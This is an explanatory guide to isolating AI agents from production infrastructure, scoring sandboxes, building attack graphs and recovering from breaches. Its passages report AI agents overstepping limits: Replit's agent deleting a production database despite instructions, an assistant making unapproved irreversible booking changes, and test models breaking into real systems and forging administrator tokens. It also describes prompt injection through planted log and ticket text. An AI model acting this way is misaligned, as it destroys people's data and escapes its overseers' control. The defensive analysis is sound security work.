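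The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with national cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to "separate high-risk agents into distinct domains". It leaves the degree of separation open, since either a namespace or a cloud account could count as a domain. In one of the document's scenarios, an attacker takes over a scheduling component that a customer-support agent uses, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

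### What each placement shares

The table shows whether an attacker who has a foothold on one side, production or the agent, can also reach the other. "Neither way" assumes the attacker finds no stored credential for the other side.

| Placement | Node | Cluster | Cloud account | Identity system | Cloud provider's systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared production cluster | Both ways, if they share a node | Both ways | Both ways | Both ways | Both ways |
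| Reserved nodes in that cluster | Neither way | Both ways | Both ways | Both ways | Both ways |
| Separate cluster, same account | Neither way | Neither way | Both ways | Both ways | Both ways |
| Separate account, same identity provider | Neither way | Neither way | Production to agent, if the agent still reads a bucket there | Both ways | Both ways |
| Separate account, separate administrators' logins | Neither way | Neither way | Production to agent, if the agent still reads a bucket there | Neither way | Both ways |
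| Outside sandbox provider | Neither way | Neither way | Production to agent, if the account holds the bucket or the sandbox provider's API key | Production to agent, if staff log in to the sandbox provider through it | Neither way, unless the sandbox provider rents from the same cloud |

The table has no column for code inside the sandbox because placement does not change what that code can do with the agent's credentials. In all six placements, hostile code can use the repository token to submit a malicious change, which reaches production if an engineer approves it.

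A managed runtime such as AgentCore belongs in the row for the account that contains it, because that account's administrators can enter its sessions.

### Reserved nodes

Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* gives lower cost and simpler administration as the reasons to share a cluster. The company can separate the agent from production with namespaces, permissions and network rules, but it has to write the network rules itself. By default, any pod can connect to any other, and traffic between them is unencrypted. The rules have no effect unless the cluster's network software supports them. Without working rules, hostile code in the agent's pod could contact production's internal services directly.

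Reserving nodes for the agent keeps it and production on different machines. *Walls Within Walls* (Allclair and Castle, 2019) points out that a node needs the combined permissions of everything on it, while a pod needs only its own. An attacker who escapes onto a busy production node can therefore gain far more than the agent's credentials.

The separation also helps protect agents from attacks that start in production. Production pods often run as ordinary containers, and without the separation, an attacker who escapes from one could read every agent on the same node.

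Even so, the Kubernetes documentation calls the risk of disclosure only "slightly lower" with reserved nodes. The kubelet's credential, or that of a monitoring pod that runs on every node, may still help an attacker reach the rest of the cluster.

A company needs two settings to reserve nodes for agents. A taint on those nodes keeps out pods that lack a matching exception, and an affinity rule in each agent's configuration stops the agent from starting elsewhere, such as on a production node. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* suggests an admission service that automatically adds the settings each pod needs. The service usually has three seconds or less to respond. If the cluster lets requests through after a timeout, a pod can start without the settings, so AWS also recommends a rule that checks for them.

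A company can benefit from both a sandbox and reserved nodes, because a sandbox makes it harder for the agent to escape, and reserved nodes limit what anyone who controls a node can reach. But Google Cloud's *Isolate your workloads in dedicated node pools* recommends reserved nodes only to customers who cannot use GKE Sandbox, Google's feature for running pods in gVisor or microVMs. GKE Sandbox already provides some separation, because ordinary pods run on its sandboxing nodes only if someone configures them to, according to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*.

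The main cost of reserved nodes is idle capacity. If the company reserves two nodes for agents that work eight hours each weekday, the nodes are idle for 128 of the week's 168 hours. The company can shut the nodes down overnight, but then the first agent of the day has to wait for a machine to start.

On GKE, a microVM also takes one to two seconds to start, compared with less than 200 milliseconds for gVisor. Each microVM uses a quarter of a virtual processor and 130 MiB of memory on top of what the agent uses, so running 40 agents at once takes an extra ten virtual processors and about 5 GiB of memory.

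### A separate cluster

A second cluster has its own API server and permissions, so a cluster administrator's rights in one cluster do not apply in the other. AWS considers the cluster the only part of Kubernetes that provides a strong security boundary.

A *virtual control plane* gives each team its own API server and database, while the teams' pods still share nodes. Kubernetes recommends it where namespaces don't isolate teams enough but separate clusters cost too much. It keeps one team's policy mistakes from affecting the others, but an attacker on a shared node can still read every pod there.

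With a second cluster, the company pays for another control plane and can't use spare capacity in one cluster to run pods from the other. AWS also warns that managing hundreds or thousands of clusters requires special tools, and that creating a cluster takes longer than creating a namespace. Those problems mostly affect businesses that give every customer a cluster. The example company would have much less to manage if it put all its agents in one cluster.

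Separate clusters give little protection if one credential gives access to both, as happened at Hugging Face. The example company should check whether its deployment tools, its monitoring systems or its nodes' cloud roles can access both clusters.

### A separate account

A cloud administrator controls both clusters if they are in the same account. AWS allows no access between accounts unless the customer grants it, and it charges for usage, not per account. AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts* rates the risk of not separating workloads this way as "High".

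Separate accounts also have separate limits on cloud requests, so a faulty agent that sends thousands of requests in a loop does not use up production's allowance. The main drawback is extra administrative work, because the company has to maintain permissions, logging and network settings in both accounts and may need to automate some of this.

The company can copy the agent's test data to a bucket in the agents' account so that an attacker in the production account can't alter the copy. This adds storage costs and possibly data-transfer charges. The company should check the files before copying them, because an automatic copy would include any changes the attacker had made.

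On AWS, companies usually group their accounts under one management account. Its administrators may be able to gain access to both sides, so the company should give very few people that role.

All the placements so far also depend on the same cloud provider. Google Cloud's *Isolate your GKE workloads using sole-tenant nodes* describes physical servers that run only one project's virtual machines. These servers help protect against processor flaws that leak data between customers, but Google still operates them.

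### Separate administrators' logins

An attacker who controls the company's identity provider can log in as an administrator of both accounts. To prevent this, the agents' account needs administrators whose logins that provider cannot issue or reset.

On Microsoft's cloud, this requires a second *tenant*, a separate directory of users and administrators. A new Azure subscription in the existing tenant is not enough because, according to Microsoft, the tenant's highest administrator "always has access to everything within the tenant".

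Microsoft (2026) describes using a dedicated tenant for systems that would face too much risk even in a well-protected main tenant. For the strongest isolation, administrators get separate accounts and devices. Microsoft also warns against hidden links between tenants. If both tenants copy their users from the same on-premises directory, a breach of that directory affects both. Password-reset emails can also link the tenants if they go to a mailbox that the main identity provider controls.

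With a second tenant, the company would have to pay for duplicate licences, monitor another set of security settings and accept slower approvals. Microsoft's *Resource isolation with multiple tenants* recommends a single tenant wherever that meets the customer's needs. Microsoft would earn more from duplicate licences, so this advice is unlikely to be a sales pitch.

### Your own cluster or an outside provider?

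An outside provider can keep the agent out of production's cluster and cloud account, and it takes over patching the hosts and sandboxes. This helps a company that patches late. A small platform team might struggle to patch as quickly as Daytona fixed its proxy.

However, the provider's staff and systems may be able to reach the agent's source code, prompts and credentials. One breach at a provider can also affect many customers at once, as the Drift thefts did.

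Tigera, which sells Lynx, a product for controlling agents on Kubernetes, argues in *The Safest Place to Run an AI Agent Is On a Cluster* that a company should run agents on its own infrastructure. Tigera says the company needs to own the network path, the identity system, the store of secrets and the audit log, and that a Kubernetes cluster is the only mainstream platform that provides all four. It says customers learned from researchers, not from their own monitoring, that AgentCore's Sandbox mode resolved external domain names. It also warns that a company that leaves a managed runtime has to rebuild its agents for another one.

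The July 2026 intrusions weaken this argument, because agents took over clusters that Hugging Face and OpenAI themselves controlled. Tigera accepts that a standard cluster is not enough, because the cluster's network rules cannot recognise an agent's tool calls and its permissions system was not designed for agents.

Supporters of outside sandboxes have products to sell too. Docker and Daytona sell sandboxes, and Amazon and Google sell both clusters and managed agent services. The two options are becoming more similar. According to Tigera, Anthropic's managed agents can run their tools on the customer's infrastructure, and the agent services from AWS and Microsoft can connect to a customer's private network.

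A company with a capable platform team can restrict and monitor agents more closely on its own cluster than at an outside provider. Without such a team, a company is probably safer with a provider than with a cluster it patches irregularly. It should give the provider only narrow credentials and keep its own logs of their use at the services that accept them.

### Placing the coding agent

The coding agent does not need access to the production cluster. It can reach everything it works with over the network from elsewhere.

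The company should therefore run the agent in a separate account under the same identity provider, in its own cluster and sandboxed with gVisor. If attackers take over the production cluster, they cannot read the agent's memory or steal its credentials from there. If the agent escapes gVisor, it reaches a node that runs no production workloads.

Separate logins for administrators would add little protection in this agent's case, because an attacker who controls the identity provider may be able to access the code host directly. Requiring hardware-key approval for releases would protect the company more.

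If a second cluster is too much work, the company could use AgentCore in a separate account. If the agent has to stay in the production cluster, it should at least have reserved nodes and network rules that block every connection it does not need.

### An agent that operates production

Suppose the company adds a second agent to look after the production cluster. This agent reads alerts and logs, restarts failed services, changes how many copies of a service run, and rolls back faulty releases.

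Running this agent in a separate account also prevents an attacker on a production node from reading the agent's memory or copying its cluster credential, and the agent can keep running when the production cluster fails. But the agent needs a credential that production's API server accepts, and anyone who can steer the agent can use that credential through it, wherever the agent runs.

A breach can also spread from production to the agent through the logs. An attacker who controls one minor service can write misleading text into its log. When the agent reads the log, the text may lead it to change a more important service that the attacker could not reach. The attacker does not need to breach the agent's sandbox, node or account.

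The Australian Signals Directorate tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a strict reading of that guidance rules this agent out. A company that deploys it anyway has to limit the agent's authority, because it cannot separate the agent from production by location alone.

Instructions in a prompt do not enforce limits on what an agent can do. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, even though he had repeatedly told it to make no changes. According to Tigera, the agent had working production credentials, and the written instruction was the only safeguard against changes. Lemkin recovered the data from a backup.

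The company could divide the agent's actions like this:

| Action | Who decides | What access the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Read the health and logs of listed services | The agent | Read-only access, with no access to Secrets |
| Restart a listed service, or change its number of copies within fixed limits | The agent, up to an hourly maximum | A request to a service that can do only these things |
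| Return to an earlier release that engineers have already approved | An engineer | A credential for that one change, which expires soon afterwards |
| Delete stored data, or change permissions, admission rules or network rules | An engineer, without using the agent | None |

Kubernetes permissions alone cannot enforce all these distinctions. A program normally restarts a service by editing the object that defines the service's pods, and the same permission lets the program change the container image or the service account. The company can instead run a small service between the agent and the API server. This service holds the cluster credential and accepts only a few fixed requests, such as restarting the search service. An admission rule can reject any other change made with that credential, in case the small service has a flaw.

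The Australian Signals Directorate guidance supports several of these limits. It recommends human approval for high-impact actions, with the system's designers or operators, not the agent, deciding which actions need it. It also recommends issuing credentials for powerful actions only when the agent needs them. Under the guidance, agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs before it goes ahead.

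Engineers should see the exact change they are approving, not just the agent's summary, and check the service's condition in a separate monitoring system.

The company should also consider whether it can undo each action the agent might take. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that made unapproved changes in a gym's booking system. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. In the production cluster, an engineer can easily remove extra copies of a service but may not be able to recover a deleted storage volume.

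Even with these limits, an attacker could get the agent to restart services up to the hourly maximum. The company therefore needs a way to stop the agent that works from outside the production cluster, such as switching off the small service that carries out its requests. An attacker who has only planted text could then cause a short outage of the listed services, but could not read their Secrets or change the software they run.

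## How should a risk assessment count the infrastructure around the sandbox?

A risk register is the list of risks that a company keeps and reviews. If the example company writes "the agent is sandboxed" in its register without naming an attacker, the entry is true, but a reviewer cannot tell whether the company considered only hostile code in the pod or also an intruder with a cluster administrator's login.

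### From a label to a claim

A more useful entry names the attacker position, the protected asset, the trusted components and the evidence. For the coding agent, it could read:

> An attacker who controls only the code in the coding agent's pod cannot read the files or memory of other pods on the same node. This claim depends on gVisor, the container runtime, the node's kernel, the hypervisor and hardware below it, the control plane, and everyone who can administer the cluster, the cloud account or the identity provider. The evidence is a check that the pod runs in gVisor, a test from inside the pod on the current node image, and the patch dates of gVisor and the kernel. The claim lapses when any component it depends on changes.

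A reviewer can dispute each part of this entry. A security engineer might point out that the test ran on last month's node image. A manager might ask what happens if someone steals a cluster administrator's login. The company then needs a separate claim about that attacker, or has to accept that it doesn't have one.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) uses a similar form for tests of AI systems. That form states what happened in the test and the assumptions needed to extend the result to real use. One assumption concerns which attacker positions the test covered. If the company has only tested hostile code inside the pod, it has no evidence about an attacker on the node.

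A *safety case* is a structured argument that links such claims to their evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that rest on outside controls, such as a blocked network, from claims that rest on the model's own behaviour. A filter around the model counts as an outside control, even if its effect looks like the model refusing. Anyone who can change an outside control can end the guarantee that depends on it, so the company has to list those people too.

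### Testing the boundary that is actually running

A configuration file records the intended boundary, which may differ from the real one. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares several incidents in which AI agents under test reached real systems. In the cases Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models had live internet access because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. The instructions described an offline simulation, and some models broke into real systems. Google's Gemini reached three real organisations in May through another unintended internet route.

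A connection attempt from inside each environment would probably have revealed the open route before the test began. Raftari concludes that operators must verify the boundary while the agent is running. The example company could do this with a small program that starts in each new agent pod, tries a few forbidden connections and file reads, and stops the session if any succeeds.

The company also needs to know how much its evidence covers. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test sessions but missed a fourth incident, from January, because it had left some sessions out. Finding no escapes in the logs is weak evidence unless the logs cover every agent pod and are kept where an attacker on the node could not edit them.

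### When any one breach is enough

Suppose the company runs a second agent, which edits its billing code, on the same nodes as the coding agent. The asset is the second agent's repository token. An attacker can get it by escaping from the coding agent's sandbox, or by breaching the cluster, the cloud account or the identity provider. The following yearly chances are invented:

- sandbox escape: 0.5%
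- cluster breach: 2%
- cloud account breach: 1%
- identity breach: 1%

If the four events are independent, the company avoids all of them only if it avoids each one. The chance of at least one breach is therefore:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

With these numbers, that is 1 − 0.995 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 4.4%. Cutting the chance of a sandbox escape tenfold, to 0.05%, lowers the total only to about 4.0%. Even a sandbox that never failed would leave a total of 3.95%. Halving the chance of a cluster breach lowers the total further, to about 3.5%.

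This result depends on the sandbox already being fairly good. If the company ran its agents in unpatched ordinary containers and the yearly chance of escape were 10%, the total would be about 13.6%. Making that sandbox ten times safer would lower the total to 4.9%, a much larger reduction than any other single improvement would achieve.

The formula gives the chance of a breach but not how much harm it would do. A sandbox escape exposes the agents on one node, while a breach of the cloud account exposes the agents on every node. A company that wants to compare losses has to estimate the loss from each event separately.

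### When one breach defeats several controls

Now suppose that before a change reaches customers, an engineer has to approve the merge and a release manager has to approve the release. Each of them misses 5% of malicious changes, which is another invented number. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of malicious changes.

Both people log in through the company's identity provider, however. Suppose that in 1% of cases the attacker controls the provider and can give both approvals in their names. The identity breach is then a *common cause*, one failure that defeats several controls at once. If *c* is the chance of the common cause and *q* is each approver's failure rate when the identity provider is sound, then:

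P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × q²

This gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025, or about 1.25%, five times the figure for independent approvals. If the 5% already includes the identity breaches, the result is only slightly lower, at 1.16%.

The table applies the same formula to changes the company might make.

| Change | Malicious changes that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 1.25% |
| Cut each approver's mistakes from 5% to 1% | 1.01% |
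| Add a third approver, equally careful, who uses the same login system | 1.01% |
| Halve the chance of an identity breach | 0.75% |
| Add an approval with a hardware key that the identity provider cannot issue or reset, and that also fails 5% of the time | 0.06% |

More careful reviewers, or more of them, cannot bring the figure below 1% while one breach can impersonate them all. The hardware-key approval can.

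The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the person with the hardware key makes mistakes independently of the other two. All three may read the same convincing summary from the agent, which is also a common cause of mistakes and which a separate login does not remove.

### "Nobody knows these probabilities"

One objection is that the company cannot know whether its yearly chance of a cluster breach is 0.2%, 2% or 10%. Companies publish few of their breaches, attackers change their methods, and a figure from one company may not apply to another. A total of 4.4% can look like a measurement when it is four guesses multiplied together. Singh and colleagues grade evidence in words because, they say, a numerical score would imply precision that the evidence rarely supports.

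The objection is right about the total. Suppose the company can only estimate the chance of a sandbox escape at 0.1% to 2%, a cluster breach at 0.5% to 5%, and cloud and identity breaches at 0.2% to 3% each. The chance of at least one breach is then between 1.0% and 12.4%. That range is too wide for the company to set an insurance budget or compare the risk with an unrelated one.

Despite these wide ranges, the company can conclude that improving the sandbox alone won't make the second agent's token safe, because even a perfect sandbox would leave a risk of between 0.9% and 10.6%. Making the sandbox ten times safer would help more than halving the chance of a cluster breach only if an escape is somewhat more than half as likely as a cluster breach. The company can choose between the two improvements by judging that ratio, which is easier to reason about than either probability. A team that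 patches its nodes within days but has thirty cluster administrators can probably tell whether its ratio is above that threshold.

The company also doesn't have to assume that the four breaches are independent. However they are connected, the chance of at least one cannot be lower than the largest single chance or higher than the sum of all four. With the first set of invented numbers, it lies between 2% and 4.5%. The chance that both approvals fail is much less certain. Two controls that each fail 5% of the time could fail together anywhere from 0% to 5% of the time, depending on what they share. Looking for shared logins and administrators is therefore a better use of time than refining the estimate of each control's failure rate.

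An assessor can also rank some of an intruder's possible positions by likelihood without numbers. A cloud administrator can take control of the nodes and read the agent's memory, so an intruder is at least as likely to gain access to that memory as to become a cloud administrator.

### Drawing the routes

An *attack graph* shows how these positions connect. Each point is something an attacker holds, and each arrow is a step that gives the attacker something more. The table lists the main steps that lead to the second agent's token.

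| Attacker has | Attacker gains | What makes the step possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a ticket | Code in the coding agent's pod | The agent follows the text |
| Code in the coding agent's pod | The node | Flaws in gVisor and the host kernel |
| The node | The second agent's token | Both agents run on this node |
| An administrator's account at the identity provider | Cluster administrator's rights | Cluster administrators log in through the provider |
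| An administrator's account at the identity provider | Cloud administrator's rights | Cloud administrators log in through the provider |
| Cloud administrator's rights | Cluster administrator's rights | The cloud account controls who may administer the cluster |
| Cloud administrator's rights | The node | The cloud account can run commands on its machines |
| Cluster administrator's rights | The second agent's token | A cluster administrator can enter the pod |

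Four routes lead from the ticket or the identity provider to the token, and three of them begin at the identity provider. The company can now compare remedies by counting the routes each one closes:

- A stronger sandbox closes the route from the ticket, if it works.
- A separate node for the second agent closes the same route even if the sandbox fails.
- Separate logins for the cluster's and the cloud account's administrators close the three routes from the identity provider. Separate logins for only the cluster's administrators would leave the routes through the cloud account open.
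- A credential broker on a separate machine, with its own administrators and logins, stops all four routes from ending with a copy of the token, although an attacker could still use the token through the broker.

Counting routes doesn't require estimating probabilities, but it gives the same weight to a route an attacker could use tomorrow as to one that requires two unknown flaws. The company still has to judge which routes are realistic.

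An attack graph also contains only the steps that the people who drew it thought of. A company that drew one before the July 2026 intrusion could easily have left out the package service. Raftari explains that ordinary reviews miss such steps because each control can look acceptable on its own, while the combination creates a path to higher privileges and the internet. He recommends testing what an agent can reach with all its tools, credentials and services together, rather than listing the tools one by one. In the example company, a tester could start with the coding agent's three credentials and add whatever those credentials give access to to the graph.

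### A grade that follows the weakest evidence

Companies that do not want to use probabilities can choose from several published scoring systems. These measure different things, and a high score in one may have nothing to do with a breached administrator.

Singh and colleagues, who work at Fujitsu Research of Europe, measure how well a test environment supports a claim about an AI system in real use. They define fifteen dimensions, including containment, observability and reproducibility, and grade the evidence for each as Strong, Moderate, Weak or Absent. The claim as a whole can get no better grade than the weakest dimension it needs:

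L(D) = the lowest e(d) among the dimensions d that claim D needs

Here e(d) is the grade of the evidence on one dimension, and L(D) is the highest grade the claim can have. In one example, an agent performs well in two test environments with imitation websites and tools. The records are complete and anyone can repeat the test, so observability and reproducibility are Strong. But there is no evidence that permission limits would contain the agent on real accounts, so a claim that it is safe to use on them gets the grade Absent. The evidence can still support the narrower claim that the agent completed its tasks with the tools it had in the test.

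For the example company, this rule leads to much the same conclusion as the first calculation. If the evidence about gVisor is Moderate and the evidence about who can administer the cluster is Weak, a claim that needs both is Weak, and more sandbox testing will not raise that grade. Singh and colleagues warn that the grade is neither a probability of safety nor a minimum level of reliability. Even Strong grades on every dimension do not prove that the controls work together.

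The paper's threat model does include infrastructure attackers, including an outsider with stolen credentials, a hostile neighbour on the same host and an insider who alters records. The paper also notes that controls sharing an "authority path" can still fail together, which would describe the two approvals above. But none of the fifteen dimensions is specifically about administrators. The assessor has to count them under containment, where the evidence includes access records and the scope of credentials, and could overlook them.

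An attacker can also corrupt the evidence. In the model used by Singh and colleagues, false records make a claim look better only if they raise every grade that limits it. A company can make this harder for an attacker on the node by keeping its weakest evidence, such as the code host's record of approvals, outside the cluster.

### A taxonomy that scores the sandbox from the inside

georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* compares sandbox products. It scores seven layers: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over the agent's actions, and logging. The strength of each layer runs from 0, for no enforcement, to 4, where the thing an attacker would need does not exist inside the sandbox. Two products with the same name for their isolation can therefore get very different results. The cloud sandbox E2B gets 4 for compute isolation because it uses Firecracker,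 but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can freely read any secrets stored as environment variables.

georgebuilds describes the most common setup, a strong virtual machine with an open network and readable credentials, as "a false sense of security". That is a useful warning, but all seven threats in the taxonomy start with the agent. They include stolen data, escape and denial of service, and none of them is an intruder who already administers the host.

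The scoring guide *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)* gives gVisor 3 for compute isolation and a Kata Containers virtual machine 4. Switching from gVisor to Kata would therefore raise the company's score, even though an attacker who controlled the node could still read the agent's memory. Moving from Kata to a confidential virtual machine would stop that attacker from reading the memory unless they could exploit a further flaw, but the score would stay at 4.

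The guide scores a layer that relies on the compute boundary no higher than the boundary itself, because code that escapes gets past both. Controls enforced from outside, such as a credential proxy, can score higher. But the guide has no similar rule for two outside controls that the same administrator can turn off. When a company combines products, it takes the higher score in each layer, even though the second product may bring another administrator account that an attacker could steal.

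The taxonomy comes with a test program that runs inside the sandbox. It can check whether a supposedly blocked connection is really blocked, but it cannot detect monitoring on the host or determine who administers it. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of Coder, a software vendor, notes that nearly all the published scores are based on documentation rather than hands-on tests, and that no layer covers what happens after containment fails, such as replacing stolen credentials. georgebuilds marks the taxonomy as version 1.0 and awaiting community review.

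The example company could use the taxonomy to choose between sandboxes and add a column listing who or what can turn off each layer from outside. If the same name or login system appears in most rows, the company has found a common cause of failure.

### RAND's levels, which count insiders from the third up

RAND (2024) defines five security levels for protecting the weights of advanced AI models from theft, each corresponding to a more capable attacker. The second level's threat model leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The third level includes them, and RAND notes that defences against insiders also help against outsiders who pose as employees. Someone using a stolen administrator login is such an outsider, so RAND's framework covers a breached administrator account from the third level up.

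The fourth level aims to stop most operations by leading state-sponsored groups. It adds confidential computing and no longer relies on software alone at the most critical points. RAND also asks for two independent security layers at the third level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth. If four controls each fail 5% of the time and are independent, they would all fail together about six times in a million. But if an identity breach with a 1% chance of happening could defeat all four, they would fail together about 1% of the time.

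RAND warns that strong protection against one type of attack, such as unauthorised code, does not make up for weak protection against another, such as an attacker recruiting an employee. Its experts broadly agreed about the first two security levels but disagreed about the highest ones. Some thought the third level's measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

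The levels do not transfer directly to the coding agent. RAND covers only weight theft and excludes attacks that alter a model or make it unavailable, but the example company also has to worry about malicious changes to its code. The coding agent's pod contains no weights, because the model runs at the model provider.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) comes closer to covering the source code the agent handles. It extends the approach to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, which companies keep in source code, documents and people's heads, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. It would apply to the example company only if the company developed AI itself. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve the fifth security level for model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of a standard for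 that level, with sections on access control, authentication and personnel security.

### Containment claims in developers' documents

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the safeguards they plan for more capable models, and system cards, which report how they tested a particular model. Either may make claims about containment, which a reader can examine in the same way as the example company's claim. If a system card reports that a model did not escape, the reader needs to know what the test environment allowed, who administered the machines it ran on, and whether anyone checked the boundary during the test. Without those details, the result supports at most a claim about code inside one sandbox.

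Figures for the model's own behaviour also apply to that first attacker position. In an engineering article, Anthropic reports that planted instructions succeed against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, and in about 5–6% of cases after 100 adaptive attempts. A company cannot treat the 0.1% as the yearly chance of a successful attack, because an attacker can keep trying. Anthropic says that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective" and cannot stand alone.

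Anthropic's deployment guidance describes controls on what an agent can reach from inside its boundary and says the right combination depends on the operator's threat model. An operator who follows it therefore still has to write down who administers the host, the cluster and the cloud account.

*Containment Verification* (2026) proposes a stronger form of evidence, a mathematical proof that the software between a model and the outside world enforces its safety rules for every output the model could produce. The proof would not rely on trusting the model, so it would hold even if an attacker had misled the model. But it would apply only while the machine runs the software as written, and an attacker who controls the node can change the software. The example company would still have to list the node and its administrators as trusted.

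### The coding agent's assessment

The table is a completed assessment for the example company. The coding agent now runs in gVisor in its own cluster, in a separate cloud account under the same identity provider. The company has not yet introduced a credential broker or hardware-key approval for releases. Both the company and the evidence are invented. The grades follow Singh and colleagues' scale and their rule about the weakest evidence.

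Repairs should start with the identity system, because a single breach there can let an attacker bypass the engineer's approval and get the administrators' logins. The next step is to check for shared cluster credentials, which takes little effort and may show that the new cluster is less separate than it looks.

| Attacker position | Claim | What it relies on | Evidence the company holds | Grade | Decision |
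|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code inside the sandbox | Cannot read other pods' files or memory | gVisor, the container runtime, the node's kernel, the hypervisor and hardware, the control plane, and all administrators | A test from inside the pod on the current node image; recent patch dates | Moderate | Accept, and repeat the test after every update |
| Code inside the sandbox | Can submit a malicious change but cannot get it merged | The code host's approval rule; the engineer's login and attention | The code host refused a test merge with the agent's token; nobody has measured how often reviewers miss a bad change | Weak | Rerun the agent's tests outside the cluster, and try reviewers on changes with deliberate faults |
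| The node | No claim of secrecy: the attacker can read the source code, the prompts and all three credentials | Does not apply | Does not apply | No claim | Move the repository token and model API key to a broker on a separate machine |
| The cluster | Cannot reach the production cluster | Separate permissions, and no credential that both clusters accept | None; nobody has checked the deployment and monitoring tools | Absent | List every credential that each cluster accepts |
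| The agents' cloud account | Cannot delete the protected audit logs | A separate log account with its own administrators and logins | The log account refused a test deletion by the agents' cloud administrator; the company kept the record and the settings | Strong | Accept, and repeat the test when permissions change |
| The provider's systems | Provider staff do not read the agent's memory | The provider's design, procedures and contract | Published audit reports, which the company cannot check for itself | Weak | Accept for ordinary code, and keep the most sensitive code away from this agent |
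| The identity system | Cannot release software to customers | A hardware-key approval that the identity provider cannot issue or reset | None; the company has not introduced it | Absent | Introduce it before any other repair |

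## What must be reassessed after a breach is found?

The first claim in the coding agent's assessment is that its code cannot read other pods' files or memory. If the company finds an intruder on the agent's node, it can no longer rely on that claim, even for the period before the discovery, because the intruder may already have controlled the kernel when the claim was tested.

### When the doubtful period starts and ends

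An alert on 19 July 2026 led OpenAI to its agents' activity. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents had written a file to the company's package service on 20 April, 90 days before the alert, and reached the internet through that service on 26 May. An investigation that covered only events from the alert onward would have missed nearly all of this activity.

A company should treat a breached component as doubtful from the last time it can show that the component was sound. Suppose it finds an attacker on the agent's node on 20 March, and the oldest trace, in a log on that node, is from 12 March. The attacker could have deleted earlier entries. If the node started on 3 March from an image the company still trusts, the doubtful period starts on 3 March, unless records kept elsewhere justify a later date. If the attacker stole a signing key and no such records exist, the period starts on the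 day the company created the key.

The period ends when the company has replaced the component and nothing the attacker obtained through it still works, which can take much longer than the replacement itself. On 9 July, agents at OpenAI obtained tokens for the package service valid for a year, and stopping the agents would not by itself have cancelled the tokens.

How much the company has to recheck depends on what the breached layer can change. The company can still rely on the code host's approval rule after a node breach, but not after an identity breach, because the attacker could have approved merges in an engineer's name.

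| Breached layer | Suspect agents and data | Suspect records | Evidence needed before agents resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | Every agent that ran there in the period, with its files, credentials and submitted changes | Logs written on the node, including the agents' own | A new node from a trusted image; new credentials; a fresh test from inside the pod; no sign that the attacker used stolen credentials elsewhere |
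| Cluster | Every agent in the cluster, its templates and standby pool, and whatever its Secrets and workload tokens open | Node logs, and any cluster records that its administrators can edit | A new cluster built from reviewed configuration; cloud roles that no longer trust the old one |
| Cloud account | Every cluster, disk, image, bucket and snapshot in the account | Logs and backups stored in the account | Administrators, roles and network rules that match an approved copy kept elsewhere; machine images built outside the account |
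| Identity system | Everything whose administrators or approvers log in through it, including merges from the period | The names attached to logins and approvals, even at outside services | New signing keys; refusal of the old ones everywhere; administrators whose identity someone has checked in person; a second review of the merges |

An agent in a confidential virtual machine is a partial exception to the first row. If the machine passed attestation on patched firmware, the company may still be able to treat the agent's memory as secret, but not its workload token.

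### Regain the issuer before replacing the token

Under long-standing guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a company first limits the damage (containment), then removes the attacker (eradication) and then restores service (recovery). This sequence does not specify which system to restore first. That depends on which systems rely on others, because a new credential is only as safe as the systems that issue it, store it and decide who may read it.

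Suppose an attacker has an administrator's account at the example company's identity provider and has used it to become a cluster administrator. The company notices misuse of the agent's repository token and starts there:

- At 09:00, the company revokes the token, stores a new one as a Secret in the cluster and restarts the agent.
- At 09:02, the attacker reads the new token from the Secret.
- At 09:30, the company finds the attacker's cluster access, removes it and replaces the token again.
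- At 09:40, the attacker adds another account to the administrators' group at the identity provider, logs in to the cluster and reads the third token.

A cluster administrator can request a new workload token for the agent whenever the old one expires.

On 19 July, during the OpenAI incidents, agents used a stolen signing key to forge an administrator token. OpenAI notes that they did not need to keep any program running in the package service, because they could create new credentials whenever they wanted. Deleting administrator accounts would not have kept them out while the service still accepted that key.

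For the coding agent, dependence gives this order:

1. **Identity provider.** The company gets in with the emergency logins it keeps offline, removes accounts and settings the attacker added, replaces the signing keys and ends all sessions.
2. **Cloud administration.** It starts with the management account, then checks roles, trust rules, machine images and grants of cluster access.
3. **Cluster.** It builds a new one and removes the old cluster from the list of issuers that its cloud roles trust. On a managed service this may be the only way to get rid of a stolen signing key, because the provider holds the key.
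4. **Nodes.** They start from images built after step 2.
5. **Agents.** They get new credentials last.

If the attacker is using the repository token, the company can revoke it in the first minute and leave the agent stopped, but it should wait until step 5 to issue a replacement. The company should also preserve copies of disks, and of memory where it can, before it rebuilds anything. When OpenAI took the compromised package service offline on 5 July, it kept the service's storage.

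Some incidents don't need all five steps. If the attacker controlled one node and the company has good evidence that they went no further, recovery can start at step 4. That evidence has to come from outside the node. A company that cannot get it should start at an earlier step, because rebuilding a sound cluster wastes a few days, but putting new credentials into a breached one means repeating the whole recovery.

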